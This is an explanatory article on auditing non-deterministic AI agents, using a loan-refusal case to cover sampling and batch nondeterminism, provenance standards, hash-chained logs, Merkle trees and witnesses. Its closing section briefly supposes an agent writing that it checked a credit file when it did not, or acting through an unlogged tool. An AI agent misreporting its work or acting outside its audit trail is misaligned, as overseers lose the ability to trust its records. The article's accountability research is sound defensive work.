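# Holding Non-Deterministic AI Systems to Account from Outside: Provenance, Audit, Reversibility and Recourse

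## Why varying outputs make accountability harder

An AI system is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input. Most systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, are non-deterministic in everyday use. An investigator who doubts a result from conventional software can usually reproduce it by running the program again on the same data. A non-deterministic system may give a different result the second time, without explaining the first. Regulators, auditors, courts and the people affected by a decision therefore need other ways to establish what the system did and hold someone accountable for it.

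Suppose a lender uses an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. The agent runs on a language model that another company, the provider, develops and serves over the internet. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. When a woman applies for a loan, the agent reads her application, fetches her credit file, rejects the application, updates her account and sends her a letter. She complains, and a clerk submits the same application again. This time the agent approves it.

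### What external accountability consists of

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A lender that publishes a description of its agent is transparent, but Bovens did not count transparency as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what the actor discloses. Consequences need only be possible, and they may come from outside the forum, as when an ombudsman criticises an agency and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

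People also call an organisation "accountable" as praise, meaning that it behaves openly and fairly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguished this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The loan applicant can use only the mechanism.

*Accountability in World Politics* (Keohane, 2006) calls accountability internal when an organisation answers to those who delegated power to it, as a company answers to its shareholders, and external when it answers to the people its actions affect. For AI systems, external accountability must also cover outsiders whom the decisions don't affect, such as a lender's regulator. In this wider sense, it means that a party outside the organisation can demand an account of what a system did, judge it and impose consequences.

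Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, applied the idea to software. He argued that people keep records about machines, but the one who answers must be a person or organisation capable of bearing responsibility. In the lender case, the lender and the provider can therefore each be the actor, but the agent cannot. Kroll also required that the records be faithful to what the system did and stay intact until someone reviews them, and that both facts be evident to the overseer and to anyone who relies on the overseer.

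Kroll's example of a computerised lottery shows how randomness makes accountability harder. A lottery draw must not be repeatable, and no winning number looks more suspicious than another. A dishonest operator can therefore run the draw a million times in private and publish the result he likes. Similarly, a lender with a non-deterministic agent could resubmit an application until it got the answer it wanted, then file only the last run.

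### Four sources of variation

The clerk's run can differ from the original because of random sampling of the next word, small numerical differences in the computation, a change to the model or its settings, or a change in the data or tools the agent consults.

Sampling is the deliberate one. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. For a token i with score zᵢ the probability is

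pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the lower-scoring tokens get a chance. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, worked through a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
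|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1 this agent denies the request about once in fifty runs, although nothing about the customer has changed. The program chooses by drawing a number between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.637 selects the lookup, a draw from 0.637 up to 0.839 selects escalation, and so on. The draws come from a fixed arithmetic procedure that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws and, if everything else is equal, the same choices. At temperature 0 programs normally skip the draw and take the token with the highest score.

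An outsider often cannot set the temperature or seed. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting but does not apply it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) found no seed setting in one of Amazon's interfaces to hosted models.

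Outputs vary even at temperature 0, when the program doesn't choose tokens at random. In the best-known demonstration, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The runs first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

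The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1230 twice. Each time, it rounds 1234 back to 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 plus 8 rounds to 1240. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this kind of difference can change which one scores higher, and every later token is then generated from different preceding text.

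Batch size changes the order of addition. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors, whose parts may finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found this explanation incomplete, because a graphics processor that repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times returned exactly the same numbers each time. A server gathers requests that arrive together into a batch and computes them at once. Its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, divide the work to suit the batch's size. In a large batch, each processor core can take a whole sum. In a small one, some cores would stand idle, so the kernel may split a sum among several cores and add the parts afterwards. The sums for the loan application can therefore be added in a different order at a busy hour than at a quiet one, and neither the lender nor the applicant knows how many other people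 were using the server.

The researchers then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after some improvement.

In newer measurements, batch-independent kernels slowed runs less than in earlier ones, but they did not make results match across different types of processor. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, used language models to judge whether device documents met regulatory requirements. On his own server, the kernels made a run take 18% longer, and every repeat on the same type of processor matched. Switching to a different type of processor changed the label,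 such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", on 34 of 776 items. An auditor who wants an exact rerun therefore needs the hardware and engine settings as well as the model. Suzuki is the sole author, and nobody outside his company has yet reproduced the work.

Changes over time are harder for a customer to see. Suzuki sent identical requests to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on two consecutive days. The labels stayed the same within each day, but from the first day to the second, one label changed through one of Google's two interfaces and two changed through the other. The model name had not changed, and he could not tell the cause from outside. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) warns that a later study using the same model identifier may get different outputs from its own if the provider has altered the model or the systems that serve it.

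The data and tools that the agent consults can change too. If the credit agency recorded a repayment between the original decision and the clerk's rerun, the agent received different input the second time. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed cannot keep a database row fixed. An investigator can keep the data the same by replay, which means rerunning a recorded step under recorded conditions. But *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the hosted model's output as something to record at the time, because a later call may not reproduce it.

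### How much the variation matters

Variation in wording alone need not be a problem. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes technical variation from variation that changes the properties a process depends on, and argues that only the second kind needs to be controlled. If an agent refuses a loan in every run but words the letter differently each time, the applicant is no worse off for the difference.

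Suzuki's main experiment bears on how often that comfortable case holds. He sent 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two routes, five times a day for two days. He asked for temperature 0, but eight of the fourteen combinations of model and route rejected the setting and Google's four ignored it, so the results mix several sources of variation. Every combination gave differing outputs for at least one prompt, and twelve changed a label. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts the five runs of a single day disagreed on, for some of the combinations and for his own server.

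| Model and route | Label | Cited passages | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column matters most for accountability because the cited evidence often varied more than the verdict. A lender could therefore show a regulator a refusal that stayed the same across runs while the stated reasons changed. These rates are for medical-device documents and would not carry over to loans, and Suzuki did not measure which answers were correct.

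Good average performance does not show whether a system handled an individual case correctly, either. The study that found Amazon offered no seed setting used a model to find personal details in medical notes. Its overall accuracy score stayed between 0.905 and 0.910 across repeated runs, although changing one early token can alter everything after it in a long output. A lender could likewise report a steady approval rate while chance decided which borderline applicants got loans.

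### Hashes and digital signatures

If a rerun cannot recreate the original output, someone has to keep the original, and outsiders need a way to check that nobody has altered it. Two cryptographic tools make this check possible.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or message that changes if any part of the content changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into an unrelated-looking one that begins 185f8db3. If the lender gives a regulator the hash of the refusal letter on the day it goes out, the regulator can later compute the hash of whatever letter the lender produces and compare the two, without having seen the letter before then.

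A digital signature is a code showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular message, though not that the message is true. In a toy version with small numbers, the provider keeps the number 7 secret and publishes 3 and 33. To sign the message "2", it raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. Anyone can check the signature with the published numbers, because 29 to the 3rd power is 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message, when divided by 33. If the lender changed the message to "3", the check would fail. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so that nobody can work out the secret number from the public ones, and the signer normally signs a hash of the message.

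If rerunning a language model produces an output that differs from the original by even one comma, the two outputs will have different hashes, so a mismatch is not evidence of fraud. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for a network on which AI agents pay one another for services, lists rerunning as unavailable for checking services that rely on a language model. Hashes can still show whether the original record has been changed. For that reason, the hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) stores a hash of each prompt and response as evidence of what it sent and received.

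### What an outsider can still ask

The applicant and the regulator may have several questions about the refusal, and the clerk's rerun, which contradicted it, weakens some of the answers far more than others.

When an agent has refused a loan, running it again doesn't change that refusal and can't establish that it happened. An investigator can still establish what happened if someone kept the application, the credit file as the agent received it, the decision and the refusal letter.

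Varying outputs make it harder to check which system made the decision. If the system were deterministic, a matching rerun would be good evidence that the lender had named the right model and settings, and a mismatch would be evidence that it had not. With a non-deterministic system, a mismatch may be ordinary variation. A match on the word "refused" alone is also weak evidence, since a different model might have refused too.

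Varying outputs most affect the question of who caused the harm. A natural test is to remove a suspected cause, such as an error in the credit file, and see whether the decision changes. But one run with the error and one without cannot separate its effect from chance. Even repeated runs provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Suzuki calculated that five identical results rule out, at the usual 95% level, only a chance of change above 45% per run. By the same arithmetic, an auditor would need 59 identical results to rule out a chance above 5%. The test yields a probability that the error leads to refusal, which may not settle whether it caused the refusal in question.

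If the record shows that the agent refused an application on a ground that a rule forbids, the forum doesn't need to rerun the agent to judge whether the refusal was permitted. Reruns can still reveal inconsistent treatment. If the agent refuses the same application three times in ten, the lender is treating identical applicants differently by chance, and a regulator may object to that whether or not the single refusal was justified.

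Whether the decision can be undone depends on the account entry and the letter, and on who they have reached. The lender can correct the entry and send a second letter whether or not the model ever produces the same output again. Answers like this depend on things outside the model, which is one reason given for the disputed claim that structural controls should take priority over methods centred on the model.

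Law and contract assign the duty to remedy harm to people and organisations, so we can also still identify who owes a remedy when outputs vary, but with less certainty. If the duty to pay depends on proof of cause, the applicant faces all the uncertainty about what caused the harm. If the lender owes a remedy for any wrongful refusal by its agent, she needs to prove only that the refusal happened and was wrongful.

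## Provenance records

A provenance record identifies the data, model, settings, tools and people that contributed to an output or action. Without one, a lender can keep the application, the credit file, the decision and the letter, and an investigator may still be unsure how these records relate to one another. For example, the agent may have read an earlier version of the credit file, or a clerk may have changed the decision before the letter went out.

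### The PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), a general format for such records published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work. Agents can be people, companies or running programs, so the lender and its AI agent are both agents in PROV.

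Seven core relations connect these elements.

| PROV relation | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Usage | The decision step used the application and the credit file |
| Generation | The decision step generated the refusal |
| Communication | The letter-writing step used something that the decision step generated |
| Derivation | The letter derives from the refusal |
| Association | The AI agent had a role in the decision step |
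| Delegation | The AI agent acted on behalf of the lender |
| Attribution | The letter comes from the lender |

An investigator can trace the letter back to the refusal, the refusal to the decision step, and that step to the application and the credit file. Because the lender delegated to the AI agent, it keeps some responsibility for what the agent did. This fits Kroll's view that only a person or organisation can answer for a machine.

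The "fixed aspects" in the definition of an entity matter when data changes. W3C's example is a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which a record can treat as two entities, the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge. Similarly, a credit file before and after a repayment can be two entities. If the record named the version used in the original decision, the clerk could check whether her rerun used the same input.

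The standard requires little detail in a record, though. A lender could state that the letter was created at 3.04 p.m. without naming the activity that produced it, and the statement would still be valid PROV. PROV also lets people group statements into a bundle and record who wrote it and when. The lender and the provider can then each give an account of the same decision, and a regulator can compare the two.

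### Recording what an AI agent did

PROV has no specific terms for a call to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) is an extension that adds them. It treats each tool use and each model call as an activity. The record of a model call links to the prompt, the response and a description of the model, including its name, provider and temperature. Another link shows which tool relied on the call. For the lender, the record would hold the exact text the model received, the model's reply, and the tool's inputs and outputs when the tool changed the account.

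To capture all this, a programmer adds a one-line marker above the code of each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper that copies what passes through it. The researchers designed their example around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, an analysis program scores them, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so an early mistake can spread to later layers. A user who spots a bad choice can trace it back through the response and the prompt to the sensor data, then forward to the later layers it affected. A lender that found an error in a credit agency's data could search the same way for other loan decisions that had used it.

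The evidence for PROV-AGENT is still thin. Souza and colleagues demonstrated example queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the laboratory had not yet finished the live connection to the sensors. They did not measure how often the records miss something or how much the recording slows an agent. Their software stored only the agent's identifier and name, although the format can also hold model and tool versions. If a provider altered a model without renaming it, the lender's record would not show the change.

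One of the queries is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision. It returns the scores, the other inputs and the model's response, but any reasons in that response are part of the model's output. Suzuki's runs showed that the cited evidence can vary while the verdict stays the same, so an exact copy of the stated reasons may not reveal what produced the decision.

### The history of a decision and the history of a model

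The idea of using such records to hold organisations to account for automated decisions goes back to *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019). Most technical research on accountability at the time focused on how algorithms work internally. Singh and colleagues pointed out that data often passes through several organisations' systems before and after a decision, and that outsiders may not even know which organisations took part. They proposed recording each decision, the chain of inputs to it, its later effects and the organisations involved. An auditor could use the record to find the step that went wrong and examine it closely.

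A provenance record can also be used to prevent a decision. In one example, a rule stops a person's data from reaching a model unless she has agreed to solely automated decision-making.

Singh and colleagues included the model's development in this history, because a model reflects the data its developers trained it on. A training set may combine sensor readings, system logs, data bought from brokers and the outputs of other models. For the lender's model, a training record would list the data sources, how the developers processed them, and the training method and settings that produced the weights, the numbers a model learns during training. This record might show that the developers used past lending decisions that discriminated against women, but an investigator would need the record of the applicant's own decision and a causal test to show that the lender refused her partly because of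 her sex.

How a company captures the information affects what it misses. Singh and colleagues distinguished disclosed provenance, which programmers write into an application, from observed provenance, which the operating system or other infrastructure collects from outside it. PROV-AGENT's markers are disclosed provenance, so a tool that nobody marked may leave no trace. Observed provenance is less likely to miss a data flow, but it can produce enormous records and cannot capture an employee's reasons for approving a change. Singh and colleagues expected most organisations to need both.

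### A content credential on the refusal letter

The applicant has no access to the lender's internal records, but the letter she receives could carry some of its own history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project, maintains an open standard for attaching such a history, called a content credential, to images, video, documents and other files. The file types added in version 2.3, announced in February 2026, include plain text documents.

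1. The letter-writing software produces assertions, which are statements about the file. One might state that an AI model generated the text. Another contains a hash of the content, which ties the statements to this particular letter.
2. The software lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with the signer's secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, the technical name for a content credential. The software can embed it in the file or store it elsewhere.
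3. The applicant's software checks the signature and, with the help of a trusted time-stamp, whether the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing. It also checks the assertions and compares the hash with the letter.
4. The software shows her the signer and the statements, and she decides how far to trust them.

If someone edits the letter with software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one. Other software may change a file without updating its history, as C2PA (2025) acknowledges. The hash would then no longer match the content it covered.

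Software can also strip out the manifest, for instance when it removes a file's metadata. The letter then looks like one that never had a credential, so a missing credential proves nothing about the letter. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes two ways to find the manifest again. One uses an invisible watermark in the content, which can hold a reference to the manifest. The other computes a fingerprint from the content and searches a database for a match. Unlike a hash, this fingerprint can still match after small changes to the file. Both methods work only if someone has stored a copy of the manifest where the search can find it. Fingerprints also match near duplicates, which could be a problem for a lender whose refusal letters all follow one template.

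*Content Credentials* bases trust on the identity of the signer. According to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a specification for an add-on to the standard, the signer is the vendor of the software or hardware that made the claim. An applicant who checks a valid signature on the lender's letter might therefore find the name of the company that sold the lender its letter-writing software, rather than the lender's. The add-on lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state what part they played in making the file.

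Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be as reliable and robust as is technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Providers must also design systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

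Under the Act's 2024 text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission later proposed giving providers of systems already on the market by that date more time to add machine-readable marks, so their deadline depends on any amendment to the Act.

The lender's own disclosure duty would not apply to a private refusal letter, because the letter is not published to inform the public, but the provider's duty to mark generated text could. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) introduces a paper on using credentials to label AI-generated and AI-modified content. A credential that is lost when the metadata is removed might not be robust enough by itself to satisfy Article 50. Even with a perfect mark, the applicant would learn only that AI wrote the letter, not which data or model led to the refusal.

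### The argument for explicit provenance

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing records are inadequate for AI agents. An agent combines a model with tools and add-on skills from different companies. The combination may cause harm even if each part passed its own safety review. Nobody designed the combination, so each company can blame another. Logs of the separate parts do not show how the parts together caused the harm, and investigators usually read them too late to prevent it. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers must build provenance into every stage of the system's life, and that the resulting records need three properties.

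Quantifiability here means that the records can be used to measure how much each component, and the party behind it, contributed to the harm. Traceability requires causally verified records of what the system did and evidence of what each party knew or should have known. Interventionability requires the system to produce the records continuously, so that someone can stop a harmful sequence of actions before it finishes.

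They define the contribution of a party p to a harm ω, given the sequence of events τ, as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. Suppose that an error by the credit agency raises the chance of a wrongful refusal from 5% to 30%. The agency's contribution is 0.25. Each party's share of responsibility is then proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. Any responsibility left over falls to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, and failed to.

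These rules fix only the ratio between the agency's share and the provider's, so somebody still has to decide how much falls on institutions. If the provider's contribution is 0.05 and both parties could have foreseen the harm, the agency's share must be five times the provider's. Shares of 50% and 10% would satisfy the rule, leaving 40% for institutions, but so would 75% and 15%, leaving 10%.

Hu and colleagues call κ a "theoretical anchor", since nobody observes the sequence with a party's decisions removed. To show that records can provide useful evidence about κ, they trained monitors on logs from four sets of test tasks for agents, including web navigation and customer service. The monitors estimated the risk that a task in progress would soon fail. They did much better than chance and better than a language model without task-specific training. One version sorted the web-navigation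 logs into recognisable situations. Its risk score was 0.510 when the agent had typed a misdirected search query and 0.038 when the search suited the task.

This is evidence that logs can give early warning of failure. But the experiment measured failed test tasks rather than harm to people, and the monitors did not estimate any party's contribution. The researchers themselves held the skill's developer responsible for the misdirected query and the platform operator responsible for a detour to an outside search engine, but the experiment did not check whether either attribution was right.

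Of the three properties, current records come closest to providing traceability. PROV-AGENT can connect a refusal to the prompt, response and data behind it, but these links do not show what caused the refusal, and evidence of what each company knew would have to come from elsewhere. Neither PROV-AGENT nor a content credential measures contribution, so quantifiability is missing. PROV-AGENT collects records while the agent is running, and a lender could use them to hold back a suspicious letter. Souza and colleagues showed that users could query the records during a run, but they did not test whether anyone could stop a harmful action in time.

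Critics could object that building all this would cost too much and favour large companies. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust is what holds agents back, citing business surveys and research on public attitudes to self-driving cars. That may be a reason for the industry as a whole to invest, but a small lender would still have to pay for the recording. Hu and colleagues also consider the objection that parties with different values will never agree on how to divide responsibility. They propose that each field set and publish its own weights for legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility, so that people can at least see what they disagree about.

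Hu and colleagues' boldest claim is that explicit provenance is the only viable basis for making responsibility "computable and actionable". This is harder to accept, because a law can make the lender answer for every wrongful refusal by its agent without measuring anyone's contribution. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can still identify the responsible parties without full provenance. Their argument is more persuasive for the later dispute over how the lender, the provider and the credit agency divide the cost.

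### Limits of accurate records

Suppose the lender's software adds a signed statement that a loan officer reviewed the refusal. The signature is valid even if no officer did, because it shows who made the statement, not whether it is true. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". Protecting stored records against later alteration does not correct an entry that was false when it was made. Singh and colleagues noted that the organisations keeping these records may face penalties because of them, or may use them to escape blame. An investigator so has reason to compare the lender's account with records that the lender did not write.

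A record of inputs also does not show which of them influenced the decision. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Likewise, the agent may have read the whole credit file but refused the loan because of something in the application. PROV has a separate relation for derivation, which requires some influence, but the standard does not specify how to establish it. If the lender's software automatically records the refusal as derived from every document in the prompt, the lender is asserting influence that it has not established.

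The record is more useful for ruling out an influence. Under W3C's definition, an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity starts to use it. If the applicant suspects that the agent looked at her social media posts, a complete record with no such input would show her that it did not, provided she has grounds to believe the record is complete.

Records can mislead even when every entry is correct. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) examines systems whose software departs from the declared rule for deciding when two records concern the same thing. Suppose the lender declares that rewording its lending policy does not create a new policy, but its software assigns a new policy number after every edit. A regulator who searches by the current number for refusals under the policy will miss those made under earlier wordings. Case proposes an audit that looks for pairs of records that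 concern the same thing under the declared rule but different things under the software's rule. One such pair is enough to show the mismatch. Her results are mathematical, with a worked example, and do not show how common the problem is in practice.

The largest gaps in provenance records tend to occur where one organisation hands work to another. In the loan case, the credit agency knows where it got its data, the lender knows what it sent to the model, and the provider knows which version of the model ran. Singh and colleagues found that in most cases organisations lose sight of data once it crosses such a boundary. A shared format like PROV would make the three companies' records easier to join, but the companies would also have to use matching identifiers, keep the records long enough and agree to share them. The records may contain personal data or trade secrets, which gives each company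 a reason to refuse. Singh and colleagues suggested that contracts could require access. The lender could negotiate such a term with the provider, but the applicant has no contract with the provider and would depend on the lender or a regulator to obtain the provider's records.

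## Tamper-evident audit trails

If the lender holds the only copy of a provenance record, it can rewrite that record after the applicant complains. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions, kept so that others can reconstruct what happened. It is tamper-evident if outsiders can detect a later change or deletion. The lender can still alter its own files, and outsiders can detect this only if one of them holds something to compare the files with.

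### What the trail has to contain

Because a rerun may not reproduce the agent's output, the trail must preserve the output itself and whatever could have made it different.

The first item to record is the model version, with any finer version marker that the provider returns, in case the model changes under the same name. The lender must also record the prompt template, which is the standing instructions into which the software inserts each application, because one edit to it can affect everyone who applies afterwards. The trail also needs any documents that the software retrieved and added to the prompt, such as the lending policy, and the agent's tool calls with their results. The seed and the decoding settings, such as the temperature, must be recorded too. The trail should also include people's decisions, such as approvals and waivers, which are permissions to depart from a normal control.

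A lender that uses a hosted model cannot always record all of this. If the provider offers no seed, the lender should note that in the entry so nobody later mistakes the blank for an oversight.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a trail that begins long before the first loan application. The model's developer records the sources of the training data and who approved the model's release. The lender records why it chose the model, how it adapted and tested it, and who authorised its use. At deployment, the lender records which version went live, with what settings, and who has the power to withdraw it. Once the agent is working, the lender also records usage, warning signs, complaints and repairs.

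In one of their invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends a product that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. Investigators need to know which version was running that day, which prompt template was active and who had approved them. According to Ojewale and colleagues, such facts are often scattered across configuration files, experiment-tracking tools and email threads.

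Approvals are easy to leave out of an audit trail. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out that the people who build and use a system may not record organisational choices because they don't realise these matter for accountability. Their approach draws on English administrative law, which treats decision-making as a process that starts before the decision itself and extends to its effects. They also warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can leave a reviewer no better informed than too little.

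Ojewale and colleagues divide the recording system into emitters, a store and an auditor's interface. Emitters are small pieces of code attached to the training software, the deployment tools and the server. Each one produces an entry in a fixed format when an event occurs. A command-line tool does the same for human decisions and prompts the person for a reason and a scope. The store accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The auditor's interface checks the store's integrity, selects the entries for one model or deployment, and exports them.

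The lender's entry for the refusal could look like this. The fields follow their schema, while the values are invented and the hashes shortened.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| event_id | 48213 |
| timestamp | 2026-10-05T15:03:41Z |
| system | loan-agent |
| actor | AI agent, on behalf of the lender |
| event_type | InferenceResponseMetadata |
| model_id | credit-model-4.2 |
| dataset_id | lending-policy-index-12 |
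| deployment_id | consumer-loans-live-7 |
| details: prompt | template 31; full prompt has hash 9b1e… |
| details: retrieved documents | lending policy, hash c2a8… |
| details: decoding | temperature 0.7; provider offers no seed |
| details: tool calls | fetched credit file; result has hash 5d70… |
| details: output | refuse; full response has hash e41f… |
| details: human decisions | release approved in event 40117; no waiver |
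| prev_hash | 77ac… |
| curr_hash | 03d9… |
| sig | the lender's digital signature |

The account update and the letter would each get their own entry. The full prompt and response are kept in a separate store with tighter access, and an investigator who obtains them can check them against the hashes.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that works this way. It shows that a programmer can add the recording with little new code, but they did not report how much it slows a system, and they left for later research the question of how auditors would use the records.

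### From a hash chain to outside witnesses

The last three fields of the entry protect it. In the library, each entry's hash covers its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the content of entry n, H is the hash function SHA-256, and the first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of an earlier hash. If a clerk changes "refuse" to "approve" in entry 48213, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 48214. The checking program recomputes the hashes in order and reports the first mismatch.

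This hash chain exposes changes made by the clerk but not by the lender, which holds the whole file and can recompute every later hash. Removing the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail only if the auditor has a recent hash from somewhere the lender doesn't control. Ojewale and colleagues make the claim without this condition, though they suggest outside time-stamping services, which could supply such a hash, as an extra.

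Suppose the lender sends its latest hash to the regulator every evening. The regulator can then detect changes, but checking an old entry against the latest hash requires every entry after it. Sharif (2026) puts a typical record at 500 to 2,000 bytes in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format. To let the regulator check the first of a million entries, the lender would therefore have to hand over 0.5 to 2 gigabytes of records, nearly all about other customers.

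A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the lender can prove that entry 3 is in the tree by supplying three hashes: that of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The regulator hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn and should arrive at the root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. With 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and doesn't reveal anyone else's application.

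The lender then signs the root, the time and the number of entries, so it cannot later disown the root. A similar short proof, called a consistency proof, shows that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps expose wrongly issued website certificates, uses the same kind of tree.

If the lender deletes Monday's refusal, it can no longer produce a consistency proof from Monday's signed root to today's. Back-dating an October entry to March also fails, because the root the lender signed in March does not cover that entry.

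A lender could still keep two trees, showing the applicant one that contains the refusal and the regulator one that omits it. Each tree would pass every check on its own. Two signed roots that cover the same number of entries but have different values prove the lender was dishonest, but only someone who sees both roots can discover this.

Witnesses solve this problem. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last root it approved and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof. Applicants and regulators accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. If there are five witnesses and a root needs four signatures, two conflicting histories would need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

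The lender can still cheat between one root and the next. If it publishes a root once a day, it can secretly rerun the system and choose which result to record before publishing the next root, like the operator in Kroll's lottery. Publishing roots more often shortens the time available to do this. Preventing it requires a recorder outside the lender's control or a way to check the random choices themselves.

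### Checking random choices

PeerReview, which Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel published in 2007, combined tamper-evident logs with witnesses for networks of computers that don't trust one another. Each computer logs the messages it sends and receives. Its witnesses replay the log through a correct copy of the program, and a mismatch is evidence that the computer misbehaved. Replay works only if the program is deterministic. Logging the random seed would make a randomised program repeatable, but anyone who read the seed could then predict the program's future choices, such as the numbers a lottery will draw.

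*CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to programs that make random choices. Its technique produces a sequence of random-looking numbers with a proof that those up to a given point are correct. Later numbers stay unpredictable, so an auditor can check past choices without learning future ones. The technique is also designed so that an honest computer can always defend itself against a false accusation.

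For a language model, the provider would have to run such a generator. If every run had to use the next unused numbers, a hidden rerun would leave a gap in the sequence. Accountable randomness can settle a dispute about the draw, but not about how the probabilities were calculated. The auditor would still have to recompute them, and rounding can shift them slightly. In the toy agent described earlier, a draw below 0.637 selected the order lookup. If that boundary came out at 0.6369 on the auditor's processor and 0.6371 on the provider's, a draw of 0.637 would lead to different actions although nobody had cheated.

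### Missing and false entries

Tamper evidence doesn't fix the gaps and false statements that any provenance record can contain. The log still passes every tamper check if the agent sends a letter through a tool that has no emitter, or writes that it checked the credit file when it didn't.

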